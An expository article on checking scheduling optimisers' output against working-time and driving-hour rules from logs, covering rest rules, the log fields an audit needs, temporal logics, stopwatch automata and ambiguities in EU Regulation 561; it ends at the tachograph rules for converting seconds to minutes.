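# Checking an optimiser's schedules against imposed rules from its logs

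## What is being checked, and from which records

A schedule assigns people, vehicles or jobs to times. Many hospitals, transport companies and factories make theirs with an optimiser, a program that searches for the schedule with the best score among those its rules allow. Some of these rules come from outside the organisation. Labour law requires rest, contracts cap the number of shifts, and safety regulations limit driving hours. A union, an inspectorate or a court may later want to know whether the schedules followed these outside rules. It can examine the log, a time-stamped record of the assignments or of the work that followed, but often not the program. An audit is such an examination by someone other than the party that made the schedules.

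Logs soon grow too long to read by eye. In the European Union, Regulation 561 limits the driving time of truck drivers, and a device in the cab records the driver's activity every minute. Müller and Joosten (2023), in *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law*, put two months of one driver's record at 87,840 entries and conclude that nobody can judge its legality without an algorithm. Such an algorithm, called a checker, takes a log and a specification (a rule rewritten in a formal language) and reports whether and where the log breaks the rule.

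### A roster for three people

Take a small clinic with two shifts a day, a day shift from 07:00 to 15:00 and an evening shift from 14:00 to 22:00. Ada, Ben and Cleo share the work. One person covers each shift, nobody works two shifts on the same day, and everyone must have at least 11 hours' rest between one shift and the next. Ada and Ben have each asked for two things: not to work on Friday evening, and not to work the day shift on Saturday. The optimiser issues this roster:

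| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Day | – | Evening | Evening | – | Day | Day |
| Ben | Evening | Evening | – | Day | Day | Evening | – |
| Cleo | – | Day | Day | – | Evening | – | Evening |

Any of three people can work the day shift and either of the other two can work the evening shift, so there are six ways to staff a day and 6⁷ = 279,936 ways to staff the week. The rest rule bars whoever works an evening shift from working the day shift the next day. That leaves four ways to staff each day after Monday, so 6 × 4⁶ = 24,576 rosters satisfy the rule.

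The coverage, one-shift and rest rules are hard constraints, which every acceptable schedule must satisfy. The requests are soft constraints, which the program may break at a penalty. Suppose each broken request adds 10 points to the score. *Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (Ceschia, Dang and colleagues, 2015) gives nurses' requests this weight in a contest for rostering programs. Cleo could take both unpopular shifts for a score of zero, but she would finish at 22:00 on Friday and start again at 07:00 on Saturday, so the program discards that roster for breaking the rest rule. The best legal score is 10, which the roster above reaches by giving Saturday's day shift to Ada. If the clinic had entered the rest rule as a soft constraint with a 5-point penalty, the program would have given Cleo both shifts, because 5 is less than 10.

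Modellers differ on which rules they make hard. In *A Constraint-directed Local Search Approach to Nurse Rostering Problems* (2009), six working days in a row is a hard limit. In the contest, the limit on consecutive working days is soft, with a penalty of 30 points for each extra day. The minimum and maximum number of shifts in a nurse's contract are also soft, at 20 points for each shift below or above them. Ceschia and colleagues print a sample report from their scoring program that shows no hard violations but 320 points for contract limits, which means 16 shifts fell outside those limits. An auditor therefore can't take "no hard violations" to mean that a roster respected every contract.

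### Turning the rest rule into a test

List one worker's shifts in order of time, and write start(i) and end(i) for the date and time at which shift number i begins and ends. The clinic's rest rule is then an inequality that must hold for every pair of consecutive shifts:

start(i+1) − end(i) ≥ 11 hours

Ben works on Monday evening until 22:00 and starts again on Tuesday at 14:00. That gives him 16 hours of rest, which is above the 11-hour minimum, so the pair is legal. Cleo's discarded pair, Friday 22:00 to Saturday 07:00, gives only 9 hours and fails. Shift times on real wards can be very similar to Cleo's. In *Quick returns, sleep, sleepiness and stress*, Öster, Tucker and colleagues (2024) compared nights in the working weeks of 90 Swedish nurses and assistant nurses. Where the rest was under 11 hours, which researchers call a quick return, on average the evening shift ended at 21:42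 and the next day's shift began at 06:54.

The subtraction needs dates as well as clock times, and it has to give elapsed time. On the March night when European clocks go forward, only 10 hours pass between 22:00 and 09:00, although subtracting the clock times gives 11.

A more serious problem is that the inequality only approximates the law. Article 3 of the EU's Working Time Directive entitles every worker to 11 consecutive hours of rest per 24-hour period. The European Commission's *Interpretative Communication on Directive 2003/88/EC* (2023) explains that this period need not be a calendar day and that the rest must directly follow the work, so a stretch of work can last at most 13 hours. A 16-hour shift followed by 11 hours off satisfies the clinic's inequality but violates the directive, so an accurate test must also limit end(i) − start(i). The inequality can also reject a schedule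 that Article 3 allows. Someone who works from 07:00 to 09:00 and again from 15:00 to 17:00 has 14 consecutive hours free before the next morning, which satisfies Article 3, but the six-hour gap between the two shifts fails the test. Temporal logics and automata, formal languages for statements about sequences in time, can express such conditions exactly, but someone still has to decide what the legal text means.

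### Four claims about one schedule

"The schedule complies with the rest rules" can mean several things:

- The planned schedule, which the optimiser issued, satisfies the optimiser's own model.
- The planned schedule satisfies the rule as written.
- The executed schedule, which people then worked, satisfies the rule.
- The rule achieves its purpose.

Ben's week shows how a schedule can satisfy the model and still break the written rule. The directive also requires a weekly rest. Suppose the clinic's programmer entered it as "24 hours free in every seven days". Ben's free Wednesday meets that constraint, because he has 33 hours off between Tuesday 22:00 and Thursday 07:00. The directive, however, requires 24 hours plus the daily 11, or 35 in total. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Daily rest is additional to weekly rest* (2023), confirmed in a Hungarian train driver's case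 that the daily rest must be added to the weekly rest, even when it comes directly before it. If Ben starts at 07:00 on the following Monday, his free Sunday also gives him only 33 hours, and no rest in the seven days from the start of his first shift reaches 35. Unless one of the directive's exceptions applies, the plan is illegal, even though the optimiser will correctly report that it satisfies every constraint in the model.

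A schedule can also break a rule because of work that the model leaves out. Ada's Monday day shift is legal only if she did not work on Sunday evening, which falls in the previous week and may be missing from the optimiser's input. Ceschia and colleagues therefore pass each nurse's last shift from one week's run to the next. The missing work may also fall under another contract. At a Bucharest university, experts held several contracts with the same employer, and their combined hours exceeded 13 on some days. The Court of Justice, in *Where a worker has concluded more than one employment contract* (2021), held that the daily rest requirement applies to such contracts taken together. A program that schedules each contract separately can satisfy its model for every contract and still give the person too little rest.

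The executed schedule can differ from the plan because people fall ill and swap shifts. For example, Cleo agrees on Friday to take Ada's Saturday shift, and the executed schedule now contains the nine-hour night that the optimiser had ruled out. A change can also fix a plan that broke a rule, so checking one version does not show whether the other follows the rules.

In a trial at a hospital in Bergen, Norway, randomly chosen units planned six months of shifts with as few quick returns as possible (Djupedal, Harris and colleagues, 2024, *Effects of a work schedule with abated quick returns on insomnia*). Payroll records still showed an average of 6.7 quick returns per worker, down from 13.2 in an earlier six-month period, while the average in the comparison units fell from 13.2 to 12.0. The trial's protocol, *Health-promoting work schedules*, had named cover for sick colleagues and short-notice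 swaps as likely reasons that some would remain. The paper does not report how many of the 6.7 were already in the plan, so the figure gives some idea of how far the shifts worked departed from the plan but does not measure it. Measuring it requires both the planned schedule and the one actually worked. The scheduling program behind the Finnish hospital data in *Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries* (Härmä, Koskinen and colleagues, 2020) keeps both the draft schedule and the final one used for payroll.

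Lastly, everyone may follow the rule without the worker getting the rest it is meant to provide. The European Commission, quoting the Court, describes daily rest as a chance to "relax and dispel the fatigue caused by the performance of his duties". If Cleo finishes at 22:00 and starts at 09:00, she has exactly 11 hours off, but a 90-minute journey each way leaves her eight at home. The log doesn't show whether she slept. Öster and colleagues note that shift workers often value the longer free periods that quick returns make possible, so she might have preferred the short night, but neither the rule nor the log accounts for that preference.

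### What the log must contain

In research on business processes, an event in a log belongs to a case and refers to an activity. *Compliance Monitoring in Business Processes* (Ly, Maggi and colleagues, 2015) adds that logs may also store the time of the event and the person or device behind it. A working-time audit needs both of these fields and several others.

| Field | Example from the clinic | What nobody can check without it |
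|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cleo, under one number for all her contracts | Any limit that applies per person |
| Start, with date | Saturday 07:00 | Rest before the shift, length of the shift |
| End, with date | Friday 22:00 | Rest after the shift, length of the shift |
| Activity | Work, break, on call | Breaks, and any limit that counts only working time |
| Time of publication | Roster posted ten days ahead | Rules on advance notice |
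| Later changes | Saturday's day shift passes from Ada to Cleo | Whether a breach was in the plan or came afterwards |
| Author of each change | Ada and Cleo, without the manager | Rules that treat voluntary swaps and orders differently |
| Version of the rules | The law and collective agreement in force that week | Any rule with exceptions or amendments |

The Court of Justice has supported the need to record start and end times, in a case where a Spanish union wanted Deutsche Bank to record its employees' daily hours. *Member States must require employers to set up a system* (2019) reports the court's finding that without such a system nobody can determine objectively and reliably how many hours people worked and when, which is essential for establishing whether employers have respected rest periods. Programs in the nurse rostering contest return entries such as "Mary, Tuesday, night, head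 nurse", which give a shift label instead of clock times. The contest bans sequences by label, such as an early shift after a late one, but an auditor cannot calculate a rest period from those entries alone. Even with the shift timetable, the auditor would miss an evening shift that ran an hour over. Start and end times can also be missing or altered in a log that has fields for them, which is a separate problem from having no such fields.

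The activity field matters because the law classes all time as either working time or rest. According to the European Commission, a break during which a worker must answer a call within two minutes counts as working time if the constraint very significantly limits the worker's freedom to use that time. A log entry that reads only "break" is therefore not enough to tell whether the time was work or rest.

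Changes are often the worst-recorded part of a schedule. A team from a Turin hospital complains in *Abstracts of the XXVI Congresso Nazionale* that changes over time can't be traced in the paper sheets and spreadsheets used for healthcare rosters. If the clinic overwrote its spreadsheet after Ada's swap, the spreadsheet would show Cleo on both shifts, as if the clinic had planned it that way.

An auditor who doesn't know which version of the rules applied can count short rests but cannot tell which of them were illegal. EUR-Lex's *Organisation of working time*, the official summary of the directive, lists possible exceptions for hospitals, surges in activity and collective agreements, and notes that member states may set stricter rules. The *Protocol for a systematic review and meta-analysis* cites a figure of 23% for European workers reporting at least one quick return in the last month.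 Some of those rests were presumably lawful under an exception, but the percentage does not show how many.

### Why the optimiser's code is not needed

A checker compares a log with a specification, regardless of how the schedule was produced. In the nurse rostering contest, each team wrote its own optimiser, and the organisers' validator evaluated the results from files describing the ward, the contracts and the finished roster. It would evaluate a roster typed in by a head nurse the same way. This is useful when the code is secret or when no single program holds the whole process. Ly and colleagues point out that organisations often run a process across several systems, without a complete model of it anywhere.

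If the auditor leaves the code aside, the verdict covers only the weeks in the log, and the auditor can't be certain what the same optimiser will do when two people are on leave. Müller and Joosten name three things the auditor has to trust instead of the code: the translation of the law into a formal language, the program that applies it, and the data.

All three can be studied on schedules that people made, wholly or in part. In the Norwegian trial, unit managers planned the shifts with help from the personnel department. *Ageing shift workers' sleep and working‐hour characteristics after implementing ergonomic shift‐scheduling rules* describes Helsinki's binding rules of 2011, which were addressed to head nurses and set limits such as 50 working hours in seven days and five night shifts in a row. Who filled in the roster does not affect whether a program can test those limits or whether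 the log holds the data the test needs.

It would be a mistake to assume that hand-made rosters and optimised ones breach rules equally often. A head nurse may leave a margin around a limit out of habit or caution, but nothing makes an optimiser do so unless its score rewards a margin. Where the optimiser's model omits part of a rule, it will break that part whenever doing so improves the score. Readers of any study of recorded schedules therefore need to know who or what made them.

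## Formal languages for writing scheduling rules

A checker needs the rule written in one of several formal languages. These languages differ in the rules they can express, how long a written rule is and how much computing the check takes. Regulation 561 on truck drivers' hours is a useful test case because its limits are precise.

### Logs as words

Müller and Joosten treat a driver's log as a word over three letters: d for driving, r for rest and w for other work, with one letter for each minute. The word dddwrr records three minutes of driving, one of other work and two of rest. A week is a word of 7 × 24 × 60 = 10,080 letters. A rule divides all possible words into legal and illegal ones, which leads to three problems:

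- **Model-checking:** given a rule and a log, is the log legal?
- **Consistency:** given a rule, can any log be legal?
- **Scheduling:** given a rule, the log so far and a number of minutes still to come, which legal continuation contains the most of a chosen activity, such as driving?

Auditing a log against a rule is a case of model-checking. Consistency checking tests whether any log can satisfy a rule, and it matters mainly to lawmakers, since nobody can obey an inconsistent rule. The same test shows whether a particular behaviour can ever be legal if that behaviour is added to the rule as a further requirement. Scheduling, here for a single driver, is the optimiser's problem. Goel's *Legal aspects in road transport optimization in Europe* makes a similar division, presenting one approach for validating planned or executed schedules and another for generating feasible ones.

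The test rule used below is the first part of Article 6.2, which allows at most 56 hours (3,360 minutes) of driving in a calendar week. The driver may spread this time over the week in any pattern, so a specification has to add up separate periods of driving.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a standard language for verifying software. It combines "and", "or" and "not" with a few operators that look forward in time:

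- "Next A" holds at a given minute if A holds one minute later.
- "Always A" holds if A holds from that minute onwards.
- "Eventually A" holds if A holds at that minute or at some later one.
- "A until B" holds if B holds at that minute or later, and A holds at every minute before then.

A log satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the log's first minute. For example, this formula requires a driver who has done other work to rest before driving again:

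always (w → ((not d) until r))

LTL handles such rules about order well, but it has no numbers. Müller and Joosten show that the most direct way to write the 56-hour rule, listing every permitted pattern of driving and joining the patterns with "or", gives a formula too long to write down. There are more than 10^2784 ways to choose 3,360 minutes out of the 10,080 in a week.

That number describes one way of writing the rule, though, and LTL has much shorter ones. For a log of exactly one week, the following formula is equivalent:

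not eventually (d and next eventually (d and next eventually (d and …)))

The formula nests "eventually" 3,361 times to rule out a 3,361st minute of driving. A program can check it by working out at which minutes each part of the formula holds. With about 13,000 symbols and 10,080 minutes in a week, this takes about 135 million small steps, which a computer can do quickly. But the formula still gets longer as the driving limit rises, and no lawyer could confirm that 3,361 nested operators match the legal text.

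Some provisions require this kind of nesting in LTL. Article 8.6 lets a driver cut a weekly rest from 45 hours to as few as 24 if the driver makes up the missing hours before the end of the third week after. *The Second Order Traffic Fine* (de Almeida Borges, Conejero Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) studies a simplified version with one log entry per hour. It proves that any LTL formula for this version, if there is one, must nest "until" at least 20 deep. The proof constructs a legal log and an illegal one that no shallower formula can distinguish, given enough weeks in each. The paper notes that with one entry per minute, the same construction could raise this minimum to 20 × 60 = 1,200.

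For rules that do fit, checking a finished log is much easier than testing whether the rules are consistent. Müller and Joosten point out that checking one log against an LTL formula takes polynomial time. Testing consistency is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast for every formula.

### Metric temporal logic

Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches time intervals to temporal operators. Its past-time version suits audits because the verdict at any moment depends only on what has already happened. The main operator is "since". *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider, 2026) defines "A since B", with an interval attached, as true now if B held at some point whose distance from now lies in the interval, and A has held at every later point up to and including now. If A is always true, only the condition on B remains, and the operator becomes "once B".

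With this operator, the clinic's 11-hour rest rule takes one line, for a log that records when each of a worker's shifts starts and ends:

always (start → not once[0, 660) end)

The formula forbids a shift to start if another ended less than 660 minutes earlier, so Cleo's nine-hour night between Friday and Saturday fails.

The check needs little memory because the program only has to store the time the last shift ended. Hublet and colleagues give a similar example, a rule that a company must notify users within 30 days of processing their data. The checker stores the current time and the time of the earliest processing not yet followed by a notification. Other formulas need more memory. According to *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026), a timed operator may need a set of intervals whose size varies, whereas "and" or "not" needs a single true-or-false value.

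An interval in MTL limits the time between two moments but does not add up separate stretches of driving, so plain MTL has no short way to state the 56-hour rule. Several extensions add counting. *Metric Temporal Logic with Counting* (2015) adds limits on how many times a formula holds within an interval. In a log with one letter per minute, the test rule then becomes "at most 3,360 d's in the week". *Trace checking of Metric Temporal Logic with Aggregating Modalities using MapReduce* (2014) describes SOLOIST, a language that can, for example, limit the average or maximum number of events per hour over the last ten hours. De Almeida Borges and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could draft and revise laws with such counting operators in mind.

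To apply the counting version of the test rule to a finished log, a program only needs to count the d's in each week. Müller and Joosten list methods for timed logics whose running time can grow like 2^(t × k), where t is the largest time limit and k is the length of the formula. With t = 3,360, even k = 1 gives more than 10^1011. Researchers developed these methods to check every run that a system could produce, which is closer to the consistency problem than to an audit.

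A checker that runs alongside a system and keeps little in memory can run into trouble when the law changes. Hublet and colleagues study when such a checker can switch to a new rule using only what it has stored. It can do so if the notification deadline drops from 30 days to 15, because it already stores how much time has passed. A checker whose old rule required nothing has stored nothing, so it cannot switch to a rule that depends on past events. An organisation that expects new rules should therefore keep the full log.

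### First-order temporal logic with sums and counts

The letters d, r and w don't identify the driver, so each driver needs a separate word. First-order temporal logic replaces the letters with records that contain data, and its formulas can begin with "for every person". *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) explains that in the metric version, each log entry is a small database that formulas can query. An entry might contain the fact drive(Ada, 17, 240), meaning that record number 17 shows Ada driving for 240 minutes.

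Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, extended this logic with operators modelled on those of the database language SQL, such as sums. In slightly simplified notation, the test rule is:

always (week ends → for every person p: SUM of m over all n, m with once[0, 7 days) drive(p, n, m) ≤ 3,360)

At the end of each week, the checker adds up each person's driving minutes from that week's records and compares the total with 3,360. The log has to split any drive that runs past midnight on Sunday into two records, one for each week. Since the formula groups records by person, it also covers someone who drives under two contracts, as long as both employers' records use the same identifier for that person.

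Without the unique record number n, the sum can be wrong. *Specification-Driven Predictive Business Process Monitoring* (2019) explains that this language first collects the matching combinations of values as a set, which keeps only one copy of equal items. Suppose the log leaves out record numbers and a driver makes fourteen drives of exactly 270 minutes in a week. The true total is 63 hours, seven over the limit, but the set contains only one item, so the sum comes to 270 minutes and the driver passes the check.

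The data also take up memory. Temporal logic without data needs only a fixed amount, according to *Efficient runtime verification of first-order temporal properties*. A checker for first-order temporal logic has to store values from the log, and the main difficulty, according to *First-order temporal logic monitoring with BDDs*, is that no limit on those values is guaranteed in advance. For working-time rules this is probably a mild problem, because a company knows who its staff are and the checker can discard records older than seven days.

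### Monadic second-order logic

Some rules depend on how someone allocates hours of rest, which the log does not record. Monadic second-order logic (MSO) can state such rules directly because its variables can stand for sets of points in time as well as single points. Its basic statements are "x comes before y" and "x belongs to the set P", and formulas combine them with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is".

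de Almeida Borges and colleagues use sets to write the compensation rule of Article 8.6. They again take one entry per hour, and assume that each weekly rest falls inside a single week. Their formula requires that there are four sets of hours: a set R of long rests, and sets C1, C2 and C3 of hours that make up for a short weekly rest one, two or three weeks earlier. The main conditions are:

- No hour belongs to two of the sets C1, C2 and C3, and all their hours lie in R.
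- In every week, R contains one unbroken block of at least 24 hours.
- For every week, the hours of R that do not compensate for an earlier week, plus the later hours that compensate for this one, come to at least 45.

Suppose a driver rests for 44 hours in the first week, 45 in the second and 46 in the third. If one hour of the third rest goes into C2, each week has 45 hours and the log is legal.

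The 56-hour rule allows 3,360 minutes of driving a week, so it can be stated without sets as "There are no 3,361 different minutes of driving in this week", although this takes 3,361 variables.

The weakness of MSO is the amount of computation a check can require. The logician Büchi proved that every MSO formula has an equivalent finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that goes through the log once. Once a program has built the automaton, checking time grows only in proportion to the length of the log. But the automaton's size can grow faster with the length of the formula than any fixed tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). Müller and Joosten reject MSO for this reason. They add that, under standard assumptions, no checking method can avoid such growth in general, even for formulas without set variables. These results concern the worst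 formulas, and we cannot infer from them how large the automaton for any particular law would be.

### Stopwatch automata

Müller and Joosten propose a different kind of automaton, which stores numbers in stopwatches. A stopwatch automaton has four parts:

- A finite set of states, each with a letter. Two of them are called "start" and "accept".
- A finite set of stopwatches, each with a bound, which is the highest value it can show.
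- For each state, a list of the stopwatches that run there. The others keep their values.
- Transitions between states. Each has a guard, which is a condition on the stopwatch values, and an action, such as resetting a stopwatch to zero.

A run begins in "start" with every stopwatch at zero. Spending five minutes in a state with the letter d produces five d's, and transitions take no time. The automaton accepts a log if at least one run from "start" to "accept" produces exactly that log.

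For a log of one week, the test rule needs a state for each of the three activities and a stopwatch that runs only during driving. The stopwatch has a bound of 3,361 minutes, and every transition to "accept" has the guard "at most 3,360". The extra minute distinguishes exactly 56 hours from anything more. If lawmakers lowered the limit to 48 hours, the programmer would change only these two numbers.

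To check a log of several weeks, the automaton needs a second stopwatch that measures each week's 10,080 minutes and determines when to reset the first. Article 6.3 also limits driving in any two consecutive weeks to 90 hours. To check this limit, the automaton copies each week's total into a stopwatch that never runs, so that a guard can test the sum of two consecutive weeks' totals. In *An automaton for road transport legislation*, Müller, Espejo Boix and Joosten give an automaton with 12 states and 102 transitions for Regulation 561.

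Stopwatch automata can express exactly the same rules about finite logs as monadic second-order logic (MSO), but only if the automata are bounded. Without bounds, no algorithm can decide for every stopwatch automaton whether it accepts even the empty log.

It is less clear whether people could read these specifications. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) warns that laws written in a formal language can be incomprehensible to non-experts and may not give explicit reasons for a decision. Müller and Joosten suggest that lawmakers might draw automata in a graphical editor, but do not examine how readable those automata would be.

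### When a rule offers options

Under Article 7, a driver must take a break of at least 45 minutes after four and a half hours of driving. The driver may instead take a break of at least 15 minutes followed by one of at least 30. In Müller and Joosten's automaton, one stopwatch counts the minutes of driving since the last complete break, and it must not exceed 270. A marker with the value 0 or 1 shows whether the driver has taken the first part of a split break. The end of a break can have three effects:

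- A break of 45 minutes or more resets the stopwatch.
- A break of 15 to 44 minutes can count as a first part, which sets the marker to 1 and leaves the stopwatch as it is.
- A break of 30 minutes or more can count as a second part if the marker is at 1. This resets both.

Here are two drivers who take the same breaks in opposite orders:

| First driver | Stopwatch | Marker | Second driver | Stopwatch | Marker |
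|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives 2 h | 120 | 0 | Drives 2 h | 120 | 0 |
| Breaks for 15 min | 120 | 1 | Breaks for 30 min | 120 | 1 |
| Drives 2.5 h | 270 | 1 | Drives 2.5 h | 270 | 1 |
| Breaks for 30 min | 0 | 0 | Breaks for 15 min | 270 | 1 |
| Drives 1 min | 1 | 0 | Drives 1 min | 271 | 1 |

The first driver complies. The second violates the rule as soon as driving resumes, because the 15-minute break is too short to count as the second part. A checker that only added up the break time would count 45 minutes for each driver and pass both.

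The last two effects overlap, so some breaks can count in more than one way. Suppose a driver drives for 1 hour, breaks for 15 minutes, drives for 30 minutes, breaks for 30 minutes, drives for 3 hours, breaks for 30 minutes and then drives for 4 hours. If the second break completes a split break, the stopwatch returns to zero. It then reaches 180 minutes by the third break, which can only count as a first part, and passes the 270-minute limit during the final drive. If the second break instead counts as the first part of a new split break, the stopwatch reaches exactly 270 minutes at the third break, which completes the pair and resets it. The final 4 hours are then within the limit.

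The automaton accepts this log, because one successful run is enough. A simpler program that reset the stopwatch at the first opportunity would report a violation. Whoever writes the specification has to settle whether the law lets drivers choose the more favourable count.

Checking a rule with options therefore means searching for a reading under which the log is legal. Article 8.9 adds another option by letting a weekly rest that falls in two weeks count towards either week, but not both. Twenty such rests can be assigned in 2^20, or about a million, ways.

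A search of this kind sometimes has a shortcut. For minimum rests of between 2 and 85 hours, de Almeida Borges and colleagues prove that every week can have its own rest exactly when two conditions hold. First, every week must overlap with at least one long enough rest. Second, if one week's only rest continues into the next week, and a later week's only rest began in the week before it, some week between the two must wholly contain a rest. For example, if a driver's only rests in five weeks are four that each run from a Sunday into a Monday, the second condition fails, and four rests are too few for five weeks. Both conditions can be written in first-order logic, so this rule needs no set variables and has an LTL version. The shortcut is specific to this rule, and another option would need its own proof.

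### What the check can cost

Without a shortcut, a checker can keep track of all the runs at once. Two runs that have reached the same state with the same stopwatch values have the same possible futures, so the program can treat them as one. After each minute of the log, it lists the combinations of state and stopwatch values that some run can reach. Müller and Joosten use this idea to prove that a check takes time at most

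O(size² · t^c · length of log)

Here, size is the length of the automaton's description, t is the largest bound on a stopwatch and c is the number of stopwatches. O means "up to a constant factor". The term t^c appears because c stopwatches, each with about t possible values, have about t^c combinations of values.

The number of stopwatches makes an enormous difference. Take t = 3,360, the 56-hour limit in minutes, and a log of one week:

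| Stopwatches | t^c | t^c × 10,080 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^7 | 1.1 × 10^11 |
| 10 | 1.8 × 10^35 | 1.8 × 10^39 |

No computer could carry out as many steps as the second row gives, even without the factor for size. Müller and Joosten calculate a factor on the order of 10^40 for the actual limits in Regulation 561 and doubt that anyone should call this tractable.

These figures are for the worst case, in which runs reach every combination of values. If an automaton has no options, there is exactly one combination at each minute, and ten stopwatches need about ten small updates. An automaton for a real law falls somewhere in between, depending on how many options the log leaves open. The bound is therefore a poor guide to how long checking an actual driver's log would take, and tests of real programs are better evidence.

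The other two problems have bounds of the same kind. Finding the legal continuation with the most driving takes about as much computation as checking a log that already includes the extra minutes. This bound covers only one driver, which may be why it seems low for an optimisation problem. A roster in which many people's schedules depend on each other would need stopwatches for each person, and t^c would grow accordingly. The bound for consistency is much higher because it contains the cube of the number of combinations.

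There is probably no algorithm that keeps the exponent of t fixed however many stopwatches there are, even if the time may grow steeply with c in some other way. Müller and Joosten prove that if there were one, a family of problems called the W-hierarchy would have algorithms of this kind too, and most complexity theorists think that very unlikely.

Müller and Joosten's proof uses the well-known problem of deciding whether k given words have a common subsequence of length m, meaning a word of m letters that can be obtained from each of them by deleting letters. For instance, dwd can be obtained from both dwwd and ddwrd. They write the k words one after another, repeat the sequence m times and treat the result as a log. They then construct an automaton whose runs pick one position from each word in every repetition. The positions must all have the same letter, and each must come later in its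 word than the position picked in the previous repetition. The automaton stores the positions in stopwatches that never run. An accepting run exists exactly when the k words have a common subsequence of length m, so a fast checker for every stopwatch automaton would also solve the subsequence problem fast. Under a slightly stronger assumption, the result holds even if the log has only two activities.

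This rules out a checker that is fast for every automaton, but an inspectorate that enforces a single regulation doesn't need one. With the law fixed, t and c are constants, and checking time grows only in proportion to the length of the log. A program written for that law can also use shortcuts such as the one for weekly rests. Müller and Joosten prefer a general checker because separate programs are expensive to write, and every reform means updating them and validating them again for legal use.

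## What happened when one regulation was formalised

The logician Joost Joosten and his colleagues at the University of Barcelona have spent several years translating Regulation 561 into formal languages, article by article. Their work is the most detailed study of turning a scheduling law into a specification. In *When logic lays down the law*, Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues (2018) disclose that Formal Vindications funded their project. The company develops legal software for road transport and would presumably benefit if authorities insisted on verified programs. Anyone can derive most of the group's findings from the text of the law, so the funding matters mainly for claims about how much damage faulty software does.

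The regulation covers drivers of trucks and buses and, since July 2026, drivers of light commercial vehicles in international transport. Besides the 56-hour week and the break after four and a half hours of driving, its main limits are:

- A driver may drive for 9 hours between two daily rests, or for 10 hours at most twice a week.
- Within 24 hours of the end of the last rest, the driver must have taken a new daily rest of at least 11 hours. Up to three times between two weekly rests, 9 hours are enough.
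- A weekly rest lasts at least 45 hours. In one of any two consecutive weeks 24 hours are enough, if the driver makes up the missing hours later.

Anyone who turns these limits into a program has to settle questions that the regulation leaves open. Jespersen and colleagues conclude that programmers rather than legislators end up deciding what is legal.

Many of the gaps are harmless. The regulation defines daily driving time as the driving between one rest period and the next, so strictly speaking, a new driver with no earlier rest on record has no daily driving time. Article 7 allows a split break only if it complies with the preceding paragraph, which requires an uninterrupted break. No split break can meet that condition, and everyone ignores it.

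The word "driving" is harder to define. Joosten and Montoya García (2024), in *Le Nozze di Giustizia*, point out that a driver waiting at a traffic light is driving at a speed of zero. A running engine would be no better than speed as a sign of driving, because the driver may be asleep with the air conditioning on.

### A drive from Sunday into Monday

Under Article 4, a week runs from Monday 00:00 to Sunday 24:00. Daily driving time is counted from one rest to the next and can cross midnight. Suppose a driver sets off on Sunday evening and has driven for 10 hours by the next daily rest, on Monday morning. Article 6.1 allows two such extended drives a week, but nothing in the regulation determines which week this one belongs to. Article 8.9 covers weekly rests that fall in two weeks, but no article does the same for driving.

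The choice can decide whether a driver has broken the law. Here are two drivers who each make one 10-hour drive from Sunday into Monday, plus three others:

| Other 10-hour drives | Sunday–Monday drive counts in the first week | It counts in the second week |
|---|---|---|
| Two in the first week, one in the second | 3 and 1, illegal | 2 and 2, legal |
| One in the first week, two in the second | 2 and 2, legal | 1 and 3, illegal |

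Müller and Joosten count the drive in the week it ends. They report that programs for reading tachographs, the recording devices in the cab, differ in which week they count it in. One program, Police Controller, lets its user either set a fixed rule or have the program pick whichever week gives the lower fine. On the lowest-fine setting, both drivers in the table comply. Two inspectors using the same software on the same log can therefore reach different verdicts if their settings differ.

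According to *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, the difficulty of calculating compliance from tachograph data has led to court decisions in Spain, France and Germany.

If the driver may choose which week a Sunday–Monday drive counts in, nobody can judge a week by itself. For example, three weeks might be joined by two 10-hour Sunday–Monday drives, with one other 10-hour drive in the first week, one in the second and two in the third. The third week is full, so the drive before it has to count in the second week. That fills the second week, so the earlier Sunday–Monday drive has to count in the first. Every week then has two, and the driver complies. One more 10-hour drive in the first week would bring the total to seven, but three weeks allow only six. The same dependence can extend across any number of weeks. A fixed rule for assigning these drives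 to weeks, such as Müller and Joosten's, removes the problem.

### Rest that a driver still owes

The compensation rule in Article 8.6 creates a similar chain. The hours that make up for one short rest are due within three weeks, and they can leave a later rest short.

Suppose a driver rests for 44 hours in week 1, exactly 45 hours in each of weeks 2 to 12, and 46 hours in week 13. One of the hours in week 3 can count as the hour missing from week 1. That leaves 44 hours for week 3, which is now an hour short. An hour from week 5 can make up for week 3, an hour from week 7 for week 5, and so on, until the extra hour in week 13 makes up for week 11. Each missing hour is made up within three weeks, and the even-numbered weeks keep their full 45 hours, so no two consecutive weeks are both short. The log is legal, although the driver took the extra hour twelve weeks after the short rest.

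Joosten and Montoya García call this property non-locality, and they cannot imagine that legislators wanted it. Judging one week may require looking back over any number of earlier ones. An inspector who saw only weeks 11 to 13, with rests of 45, 45 and 46 hours, could not tell whether the extra hour in the last rest was surplus or made up for an earlier shortfall.

How serious this is in practice depends on where the log begins. A checker that starts with the driver's first week only has to keep track of missed rest that has not yet been made up. Müller and Joosten calculate that a driver who obeys the law never has more than two short weekly rests to make up at once, because they can occur at most every other week and each must be made up within three weeks. If the log begins later, the checker cannot reconstruct the missed rest and needs either the older records or a statement of what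 the driver still had to make up when the log began.

Jespersen and colleagues found another gap in the same article, which sets a latest date for the compensation but no earliest date. Under a literal reading, a long rest three years ago could make up for a short one today. A driver who expects a heavy week might reasonably want to rest more in advance, but the researchers object that people cannot save up sleep.

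### How seconds become minutes

All these limits assume that somebody has already labelled each minute as driving, rest or other work. Tachographs record by the second. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) prescribes how to convert the seconds, in two rules:

- **Rule 51:** a minute that lies between two driving minutes counts as driving.
- **Rule 52:** any other minute takes the label of the longest unbroken activity within it. If two are equally long, the later one decides.

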